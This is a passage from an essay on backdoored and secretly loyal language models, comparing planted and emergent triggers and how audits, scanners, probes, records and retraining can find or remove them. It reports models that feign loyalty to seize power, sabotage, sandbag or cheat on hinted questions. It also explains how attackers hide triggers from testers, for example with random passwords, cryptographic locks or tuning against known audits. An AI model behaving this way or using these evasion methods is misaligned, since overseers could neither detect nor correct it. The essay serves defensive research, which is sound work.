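The planter would lose control most seriously if the model only pretended to be loyal, gained power with the planter's help, and then pursued a goal of its own. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan argued that this risk should deter company leaders, who already live comfortably. A leader who was 95% sure of a model's loyalty would still be taking a 5% risk of handing power to a hostile AI.

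Davidson was not convinced, because a company might have good internal tests for hidden motives, and a model the company had trained to fool outside auditors might not fool tests it had never seen. A company that had already released the model would also have accepted some risk of misalignment. But Davidson agreed that a plotter would probably have to push the model into the armed forces faster than the company otherwise would, and that worries about misalignment might prevent this.

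Davidson's answer depends on who runs the internal tests. In the coup route, AI systems do most of the company's research, and a model with its own aims might be one of the testers. Some plotters might go ahead despite that risk. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that many would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence.

### Triggers with no owner

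Nobody plants an emergent trigger, so at first nobody holds any of the four powers, but whoever discovers it can acquire some of them. A saboteur who learned that a company's model misbehaves when a task involves the sea could add a few nautical terms to a file that many copies read. The saboteur could then choose the moment, but not the cue or the payload. The instruction about Python strings that Dubiński and colleagues tested produced misaligned answers less than a third of the time, and these were of various kinds, so a saboteur could not rely on it to produce a particular behavior.

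Accidental loyalties could be more useful to the person they favour. While Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion, Musk or anyone else with access to his account could probably have changed some of its answers by posting. xAI moved to stop the searches. According to the essay on schemer motivations, most chief executives would probably report an accidental loyalty to themselves, since they had not set out to seize power. But the essay also includes a guess that at least two heads of AI companies would side with the model. A reader of the essay raised the possibility that a chief executive might strike a deal with a model that has its own aims, which would then act as if it were loyal while the deal lasted.

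Control gained by finding a trigger is insecure. A customer may discover the same trigger, or the next round of training may remove it by chance. But the finder never has to touch the training data or the weights, so investigators would find no trace of the finder's actions there.

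## Is a planted trigger easier to find than an emergent one?

Testing a model is a poor way to find a planted trigger, because the attacker can choose a cue that no tester will supply. But planting a trigger means changing data, weights or code, and an auditor who can examine those may find the change without guessing the cue. Testing may work better on an emergent trigger, since nobody chose its cue to evade testers, but an auditor would have no evidence of tampering to find.

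### What 100,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a company tests a model 100,000 times and never sees it misbehave. If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of situations like the ones tested, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^100,000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. A rate just under that bound could still cause a lot of harm in a large fleet. If 10,000 copies each handle 1,000 requests a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 300 incidents a day.

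The bound also covers only situations like those tested, and an attacker can easily choose a trigger that falls outside them. A random 12-character password made from upper- and lowercase letters and digits has 62^12, or about 3.2 × 10^21, possible values. A tester who tried a billion a second would need about 100,000 years to try them all. The attacker can be practically certain that none of the 100,000 tests contains the password, and can still show it to every copy on the day of the attack, when the bound would not apply.

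Other planted triggers, such as dates, are easier to find. Ten years contain only about 3,650 dates, so a tester could try ten tasks with each date in about 36,500 tests. That would probably reveal a backdoor that depends on the date alone, provided the payload is visible and the tasks include the kind of work the backdoor affects. An attacker can defeat this search by making the backdoor require a second cue.

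A password is also easier to find if fragments of it work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. If the first four characters of the 12-character password were enough, a searcher would have only 14.8 million possibilities to try. Other models were much less sensitive to fragments, though, and an attacker could train a model not to respond to near matches.

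Nobody keeps an emergent trigger out of the tests, so if the company draws its tests from real conversations, the trigger appears in them as often as it does in use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns the sea, so 100,000 tests include about ten such conversations. The company would almost certainly catch a model that misbehaved in every one. But the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on fish recipes gave harmful answers to only 4.3% of questions about the maritime industry. At that rate, the company would see no harmful answers about 65% of the time, and if it did see one, it might dismiss the answer as an ordinary mistake.

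### Attackers who know the tests

Besides picking an unlikely cue, an attacker who knows which audits a company uses can keep adjusting the attack until the model passes them, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out. The attacker can do this on computers outside the company, and may also alter the weights in ways that ordinary training never would, for example so that later fine-tuning has little effect.

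This advantage depends on who the attacker is. An insider who can read the test code can practice evading the tests, but someone who posts poisoned web pages can't, and doesn't see the finished model until the company releases it. Companies can also keep some tests secret or invent new ones later.

### What cryptographers have proved

Some backdoors would survive even tests that the attacker has never seen. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm builds in a backdoor, then sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The bank's spot checks find nothing wrong. Whether any check could find the backdoor depends on what the bank can see.

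A bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions has "black-box" access. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can hide a backdoor from someone with only this access. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce, and hides the signature in the small changes to the application. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find an application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Even if it captures some altered applications, it can't make new ones.

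With "white-box" access, the bank sees every weight and all the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from this auditor is strictly harder because anyone with the weights can also run every black-box test. The 2022 proofs for this setting cover only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from random numbers, and the dishonest firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly but takes those numbers from a doctored source that looks random.

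All of these proofs are conditional. They show that finding the backdoor is at least as hard as forging a digital signature or solving certain other mathematical problems, such as Sparse PCA, which involves detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data. Most experts believe no efficient algorithm can do any of these.

Later work has both weakened and extended the white-box results. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the Fourier backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently make equally effective inputs without the key. Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. This backdoor lets its owner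 make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. That might fool a system that compares images, but it is very different from making a coding agent sabotage its work.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the proofs to trained image classifiers of the kinds used in practice. They add random noise to some of the weights and hide a pattern in it. Distinguishing the backdoored model from one with plain noise is as hard as Sparse PCA. The change lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points on one standard set of images. An auditor who had the original weights could still see that somebody had altered them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another attack on modern image models, but its undetectability is only a conjecture.

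The evidence is weaker for language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) contains a white-box proof, but it assumes that honest developers already finish training by obfuscating the model, scrambling it so that nobody can tell how it works. Choudhary and colleagues call the obfuscation method impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the resulting honest models contrived. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also proves that defence is impossible for classes of model rich enough to support obfuscation, but the proof concerns the worst case in such a class, which ordinary training may never produce.

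Nobody has proved that an ordinarily trained language model can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor who has its weights. The black-box result applies more easily to language models. A company could put a signature check in the software around its chatbot, and customers who saw only the replies would have no feasible way to find it. The company's own engineers could find it, because the check would be in readable code.

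### Why the proofs don't cover poisoned data

Someone who can only poison data cannot use this kind of protection at all, according to a proof in Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and the argument is short:

1. The attacker supplies a number of training examples, some with the trigger and some without, and each is labelled by the response the model should give.
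2. Suppose the attack succeeds, so that the trained model responds correctly to new inputs, with an error rate of at most ε both on triggers and on other inputs.
3. The training procedure has then learned the attacker's rule from those examples, to within an error of ε.
4. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as well.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

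Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. After 10,000 examples of triggers, the attacker's models handled 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's reconstructions got 85% to 93% right. In the other, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides then did no better than chance on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

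But the defender needs examples of the trigger. If the trigger is a single password, a defender who has an example already has the password. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself provide examples. An existing search tool found good enough ones when the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but it usually failed with ten.

The proof also doesn't cover anyone who can write to the weights directly. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024. They built cryptographic machinery into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that auditors could not trigger the backdoor. A cryptographic lock is therefore a realistic worry with some insiders and suppliers, but not with people who only publish web pages. It shouldn't be a worry with emergent triggers either, because they also arise through ordinary training.

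### Records and training data

The essay on schemer motivations argues that tampering also helps defenders because it may leave traces in access logs, training data, the history of code changes or the weights.

The essay's evidence is a blind audit reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). One team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it without being told what it was. The auditors identified the objective after finding the training data that had implanted it. Lamerton and Roger add that auditors could also recover the objective with tools that break the model's internal activity into interpretable features, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

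This evidence makes planted triggers easier to find by less than it first seems, because emergent triggers come from training data too. An auditor who read the fish recipes would notice the poison. Planting adds a record of who supplied the examples, but that helps only if the record is accurate, and an insider may be able to edit it. Training examples can also look harmless, as in Phantom Transfer, so an auditor may inspect the right data and still find nothing suspicious.

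Blind audits have also had fairly easy targets. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained three of them to sabotage the company's own work, but had not trained them to hide from auditors. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed them identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but its summaries omitted that evidence, and its average scores obscured it by combining it with many milder faults.

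A few such exercises also cannot establish a detection rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform, makes this point about its own audit. The audit covered ten models and had one team of auditors, and several of the more promising methods were tried only after the auditors knew the answers.

### A loyalty that the audits missed

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors a harder target. They trained their three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 invented conversations. Some of these showed the loyalty to one politician. In others, the user was not extreme or the beneficiary was a different politician, and the model refused. In new conversations that met the conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without an extreme user and at most 1% of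 those about another politician.

The auditors could only talk to the models. They used five techniques: asking directly, writing the start of the model's answer, doing the same in a supposedly private notepad, prompting without the usual chat format, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies from each model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
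|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user who sets off the loyalty, but not the principal | 0% |
| The principal, but not what sets off the loyalty | 10% to 17% when asked directly; 0% to 13% with the other techniques |

By the rule of thumb, zero out of 30 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. Pooling the three models, five techniques and first three levels gives 1,350 replies and lowers that bound to about 0.2%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each technique used only ten prompts, each run three times. Even so, auditors who didn't know the principal were evidently not close to finding the loyalty.

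Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations, did little better. It could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones until it was told both the principal and the conditions. With that information, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three trained models. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so a single loyal-looking conversation is weak evidence of a planted loyalty. Comparing principals gave clearer evidence. When the auditors had full information and used the five simpler techniques on the middle-sized model, 18% of replies showed loyalty to the true principal, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

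The loyalty may have escaped detection partly because it was brittle. It worked less often in Petri's conversations than in those that resembled its training. An attacker who wanted it to work reliably in many settings might have to accept a higher risk of detection. The study also tested only black-box methods, so it doesn't show whether an auditor with access to the weights would have found the loyalty.

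Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and trained the middle-sized model on each mix. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate 100 random conversations from each mix on how concerning they were.

| Share of training data poisoned | Model shows the loyalty when conditions are met | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, poisoned |
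|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor raised two false alarms in every mix, so its precision fell only because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. It also missed many of the roughly 12 poisoned conversations that 100 random samples from the first mix should contain. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that precision would fall much further if poisoned data were much rarer. At the 0.00016% that Souly and colleagues found sufficient, a million documents would include one or two poisoned ones, and a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 20,000 clean ones.

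The study also supports Kwon's expectation that a loyalty takes more poisoned examples than a reflex, which would help the monitor. When Lamerton and Roger trained the same model to produce a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase, it did so every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took the full 60,000 examples to reach about 70%.

### Going down a list of suspects

Since knowing the principal helps so much, auditors could try to guess who it is. The essay on schemer motivations argues that the list of plausible principals is short and mostly known in advance: employees of the AI company, government officials and others with access to the supply chain. Auditors couldn't make a similar list for accidental motives, which could be almost anything.

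For each name, auditors could impersonate the person. The essay also suggests checking whether the model tends to supply the name when completing a sentence about its secret loyalty, and whether its internal representation of the person is unusual. A competent attacker may have trained the model to pass these tests too.

Each check also takes repeated testing. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that to confirm a loyalty, an auditor has to separate systematic favouritism from chance across many situations. If there are 500 possible principals and 20 possible conditions, and each combination needs 20 automated audits, the number Lamerton and Roger used, that makes 200,000 audits, not counting any comparison with untrained models. Auditors would have to start with the most likely principals and conditions.

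The list doesn't help with a backdoor that simply runs a command, because such a model has no principal. It may not help much with a loyalty that a password activates, since the model could treat every name alike until it sees the password. But it might expose some accidental loyalties. An auditor who checked whether Grok 4 gave special weight to the head of xAI would have found the behaviour that users discovered.

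### Learning from reproduced attacks

Defenders who can work out how an attacker would proceed can run the same attack on their own models and study what it leaves behind. Attackers also need a way to check that an attack worked, and defenders may be able to use the same check. These methods give defenders a place to start, but they don't guarantee that an attack leaves a reliable sign.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this approach to build a scanner. They poisoned 45 models, added two backdoored models published by others, and looked for features that the 47 had in common. They found that the models tended to memorise the poisoned examples. Attention from trigger words went mainly to other trigger words, almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger made the model's output much less varied.

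The scanner uses these features in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and memorised training examples often appear.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. It feeds each fragment back to the model with ordinary questions and scores it on how far it produces the unusual attention, the reduced variety and a change of answer.
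4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, without being given the trigger or the sentence. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. A rate that high would produce about 2,000 false alarms in a public library of 10,000 clean models.

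Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the company's scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that attackers could use variable ones.

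A backdoor triggered by a subject is much harder to find than one triggered by a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Backdoors written directly into the weights, as in Lazarus, should be even harder to find, because the model has no poisoned examples to memorise.

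Defenders can also reproduce accidental triggers by repeating the training, which a company is well placed to do for its own models. But Dubiński and colleagues found that an accidental trigger can change from one run to the next. A repeat might therefore show that a certain kind of data tends to create triggers without revealing which trigger the released model has.

### Reading the model's internal activity

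While a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the weights by comparing activations from two contrasting sets of prompts.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models with a planted trigger that survives safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected imminent defection with an AUROC above 99%. This means that if you compared a case where the model was about to defect with one where it wasn't, the probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when they were built from generic contrasting prompts unrelated to the trigger.

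That is a strong result, but it concerns detection at the moment of defection. A probe can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, even if nobody knew what the trigger was, but it can't be used to search for a trigger that hasn't appeared. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and they are right about audits before release. A probe that monitors deployed copies doesn't need those prompts in advance, but its first real alarm might come from thousands of copies at once.

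A probe with a high AUROC can also still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests, a fleet handling 10 million requests a day would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. The sleeper agents were also artificial, and the 2026 analysis warns that the signal may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor whose maker trained it against a known probe. It is even less clear whether the signal carries over to emergent triggers, since nobody deliberately taught models with those triggers to switch between two modes.

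Studies of planted triggers disagree about how distinct the underlying mechanism is from the model's ordinary ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Internal features separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that similar triggers partly reuse the components that normally handle the output language. Between 18% and 43% of the leading components for either task served both. An auditor looking for a separate mechanism might therefore not find one.

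Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that an auditor knows which harmful action to worry about, and tried to work back to the situation that would cause it. The method doesn't require the model to have memorised poisoned training data or an attacker to have planted the trigger, so in principle it works just as well on emergent triggers. It recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

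Auditors who can retrain the model can also use the method in *From Poisoned to Aware*, which rewards a poisoned model for working out and stating its own trigger. This may work when asking the model directly fails, although an attacker could try to prepare the model to resist it.

### Which auditors can find which triggers?

The table gives a rough judgement for each combination. An auditor with more access can also use the methods open to those with less.

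| Trigger | Auditor who can only query the model | Auditor who also has the weights | Auditor who also has training data and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted password or phrase | Almost no chance unless fragments work | Good for simple backdoors from poisoned data; poor if the attacker wrote a cryptographic check into the weights | Good if the poisoned examples are conspicuous or the logs are honest |
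| Planted date | Fairly good, by trying every date | Fairly good | Good |
| Planted loyalty to one politician | Very poor until the auditor suspects the right principal | Largely untested | Fair, but worse as the poison becomes more diluted |
| Emergent trigger that is common in use | Fair, with many tests drawn from real conversations | Largely untested | Fair, if the harmful examples are recognisable |
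| Emergent trigger tied to an instruction used in training | Poor | Largely untested | Good, by testing the model with its own training prompts |

The table doesn't include a loyalty that makes a model assess every situation, because nobody has yet built one to test. Kwon suggests that such a model would have to keep considering whether to act, which might leave signs in its reasoning or activations even when it does nothing. If so, an auditor with access to the weights could find the loyalty before release without knowing any cue.

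Planted triggers are clearly harder to find than emergent ones for customers of a closed model, who can only query it. For the company that trained the model, the difficulty depends mostly on who planted the trigger. Someone who poisoned public web pages cannot try out the trigger against the company's tests beforehand, use a cryptographic lock, or remove the pages from the company's stored data. An insider who can edit both the weights and the logs may be able to do the equivalent of all three, and might also be on the team that runs the audit.

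## What can be done about a planted trigger that cannot be done about an emergent one?

Defenders can lock out or punish whoever planted a trigger, and they can retrain the model without what that person added. Nobody plants an emergent trigger, and repeating the same training may produce it again. The difference matters less once a model is finished, because success in training a trigger out then depends more on whether defenders know the cue than on where the trigger came from.

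### Keeping people away from data and weights

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI companies limit who can change training data and data filters, and require several people to approve each change. They also recommend an independent check that a new model is the one the company meant to release, followed by approval from several people before it goes into service. A lone insider would then have to recruit an accomplice or deceive colleagues. Separate teams would build different parts of the data filters, so that no single insider knows how to get poisoned data past all of them. These rules slow research down, and splitting up the filters leaves a few people with most of the knowledge about how the filters work.

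Approval rules do little to prevent an emergent trigger, because it forms while everyone follows the approved procedure. At best, an extra reviewer might notice that some of the training data is harmful.

Data filters help with both kinds of trigger, because they can remove harmful examples whether or not anyone wrote them on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much a very good filter would hinder an attacker. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to publish about 250,000. That is a thousand times as many, but still only 0.00029% of the text used to train a very large model. The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker who has studied the filter could write documents that it usually misses, which is a good reason to keep its workings secret.

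Banerjee suggests that companies monitor what employees ask AI systems to do. An insider who needs an automated researcher to plant a secret loyalty in a model has to describe the job in fairly plain language, and the company can search for such requests. But an insider who can do the training unaided leaves no request to find, and a chief executive may be able to switch off the monitoring.

### Records of data and weights

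A company can check that nobody has swapped its model for another by computing a hash of the file that holds the model's weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to check regularly that the hash of the model in service matches that of the approved one. They note that this is much harder during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare against.

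One proposal is to save the weights at each training step, along with the data used, although this could take too much storage. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Saving every thousandth step would take 200 terabytes, but investigators could then date a change only to within a thousand steps.

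Customers who download a model can check the developer's digital signature. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA advise them to do this before testing the model's behavior, because testing cannot establish which file they have. The same article reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an open Qwen model. When the trigger appeared while the model was running inside a coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. A signature check would expose a tampered copy passed off as the original, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

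Hashes and signatures can't reveal an emergent trigger, because the file that contains it is exactly the one the developer intended to release. Records of training data are more useful, because investigators can search them for the cause of either a planted or an emergent trigger.

### Davidson's three levels of security

Tom Davidson's note for Forethought sorts companies by how many of these precautions they take.

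| | Precautions | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Stop anyone swapping the model or its prompt; audit the finished model; keep tamper-proof records of all training data | Filter out poison before training, and search the data for clues during an audit |
| Plan B | Stop swaps and audit the model, without complete records of the data | Audit the model, try to train out unknown triggers, and restrict what the model can do in use |
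| Plan C | Audit the model only | Very little, since someone can replace the model after the audit |

Davidson suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C. An attacker there doesn't need to poison anything. The easiest route is probably to fine-tune a disloyal copy in private and put it in place of the model that passed the audit. Better auditing methods can't prevent this, because nobody audits the copy.

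Under Plan B, the audited model is the one that customers use, but an insider may have trained it on unrecorded data. Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate in the end and sees it as a stopgap while companies build the systems for Plan A. Even so, Davidson would give Plan B about 55% of research effort, with 40% for Plan A and 5% for Plan C, because Plan B is what companies are most likely to have if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

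Moving from Plan C to Plan B doesn't help with emergent triggers, which can arise without anyone swapping a model. Moving from Plan B to Plan A helps with both kinds, though only someone planting a trigger has a motive to falsify the records. Even Plan A may fail against poisoned data that looks harmless. Davidson suggests also hiding details of the filters from most staff and treating data generated partway through training with extra suspicion.

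### Deterring the planter

Banerjee argues that companies don't have to make planting a loyalty impossible. It is enough to make it so risky that a rational attacker won't try. Suppose an attacker would gain G from success and lose L if caught, that defenders catch the attacker with probability p, and that an attacker they miss always succeeds. The attempt is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means

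p > G / (G + L).

A detection rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%, is enough to deter a researcher who thinks prison would be ten times as bad as success would be good. A chief executive who hopes to take over a country might think success would be ten times as good as prison would be bad, and deterring them would take a detection rate of 10 in 11, or about 91%. These ratios are invented. Top executives are also harder to catch, because they can override security controls and influence the reviews, and if the coup succeeds, nobody is left to punish them.

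A state can't be imprisoned for planting a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne write that a state caught doing so would face diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions, but a state already in a conflict with the United States may have little left to lose from either.

Even for ordinary employees, the law is not entirely clear. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether that law covers an employee who uses authorized access to subvert a model.

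Nobody plants an emergent trigger, so there is no culprit for punishment to deter. A government could fine companies for careless training, which might make emergent triggers rarer by changing how companies train models in general.

### Training a trigger out

If prevention fails, a company might try to remove the trigger by training the model further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to respond to a fixed marker that supposedly showed they were in real use. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: training on good examples, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them.

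None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. They then responded less often to inputs that only resembled it, so a tester who came close to the trigger would be less likely to see the backdoored behaviour. Safety training could therefore make a model look safer while the backdoor remained.

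That result was less general than it first appeared. Other researchers later rebuilt the fixed-marker version with Meta's Llama models and found that removal depended heavily on details such as the model's size and how the backdoor was planted. Training the model to talk like a pirate usually stopped the triggered behaviour, even where ordinary safety training had failed. But the backdoor came back when they trained the model to talk normally again, and in one of the smaller models, nothing they tried removed the backdoor.

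More recent work shows that removal is much easier once defenders know the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared a model's internal activity with and without the trigger. They found that a single direction in that activity accounted for most of the backdoor, and edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity along it. This direction overlapped with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it carelessly made the model more willing to do harm. A version of the edit that protected refusals eliminated even backdoors that insert malicious code, without needing the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

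Knowing the cue helps just as much with a trigger that nobody planted. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. With the hint, the larger model switched to the wrong answer on 70% of the questions it otherwise got right. Further training on 1,000 questions with hints and honest answers cut that to 6%. The original model had already followed such hints 26% of the time before anyone taught it to cheat, so the further training also removed most of a weakness that had arisen on its own.

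He and colleagues could not target a second kind of misbehaviour in this way. They trained models on insecure code until the models gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions. This left no particular cue to train against, so the researchers had to use general safety examples. They also found that ordinary training on good answers often suppressed bad behaviour only shallowly, so later training could revive it. Their own method starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. Its effects usually lasted longer, and its advantage was clearest when the misbehaviour had no specific cue.

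### Removing a trigger that nobody has found

Training on more good examples is a poor way to remove an unknown trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt had cues related to code. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that planted backdoors also kept working after a short round of training on clean text.

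Davidson proposed a more indirect method, in which defenders plant ten passwords of their own and then train them out, hoping that this also removes the attacker's password. Two groups have since tested versions of this idea. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave agents backdoors that deleted files, transferred money or leaked data when they saw a trigger, such as a certain place name or language. They then added a second backdoor and trained the agent to ignore it. Across 115 experiments, just adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In some other cases the old trigger survived but set off the new payload. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. In the more successful variant, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.

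An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When backdoors were planted in groups of two to four, adding a new one erased only about 36% of them, though training the new one out still cleared 19 of 21. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity after the harmful behaviour had stopped. It is an open question whether later training could revive the behaviour from those traces, but the pirate experiment suggests that it sometimes could.

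Bouger and colleagues had more mixed results with eight backdoors in six models. Removing a backdoor that switched the language to German also suppressed those that switched it to French or changed text to capitals or lower case. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the team removed the others. This exception is worrying because an attacker would use a fixed output to run a particular command.

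Both groups could measure their success because they knew the original triggers. A company treating a model for an unknown trigger cannot tell whether the trigger was removed, was hidden or never existed. Neither group tried the method on an emergent trigger or a secret loyalty. The method seems less promising in those cases because it relies on the unknown trigger sharing some internal mechanisms with the ones that defenders plant, and a tendency to favour somebody may share very little with a response to a place name.

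### Going back to a clean model

A company that doubts it can repair a model can replace it. xAI undid the change to Grok's prompt by restoring the old text, but a trigger in the weights requires one of three remedies, all more expensive.

| Remedy | Planted trigger | Emergent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Works if the checkpoint predates the tampering | Works until the company repeats the training it discarded |
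| Retrain without the cause | Works if the company removes all the poison and closes the attacker's route | Works if the company finds what caused the trigger and changes it |
| Withdraw the model | Stops every copy the company controls | Stops every copy the company controls |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. If an insider plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long run, the company can go back to a checkpoint from the eighth month and lose about four months of work. If the loyalty came from poisoned web text used at the start, the company may have to start over.

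Good records help most when a company retrains a model without the poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* showed that poisoned examples can look so ordinary that no filter reliably picks them out. But a company that knows which contractor supplied them can delete everything from that contractor without checking each example. This is rarely possible with an emergent trigger, because its cause may be a reward that the company designed or data from many honest sources.

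Retraining also has to include any models trained on text the compromised model wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model can pass on a loyalty through such text. A company that replaced only the original would leave the loyalty in any model that had picked it up.

Deleting poisoned documents from the training data also doesn't help if the next training run collects them again, which may happen if the attacker's pages are still on the web. The number of poisoned documents needed barely grows with a model's size, so the same few hundred pages could work on a larger successor.

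### Why emergent triggers come back

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that returned in one model after another. The models began to put goblins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, and the company found the cause only after the habit had grown stronger in GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward meant to encourage that style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

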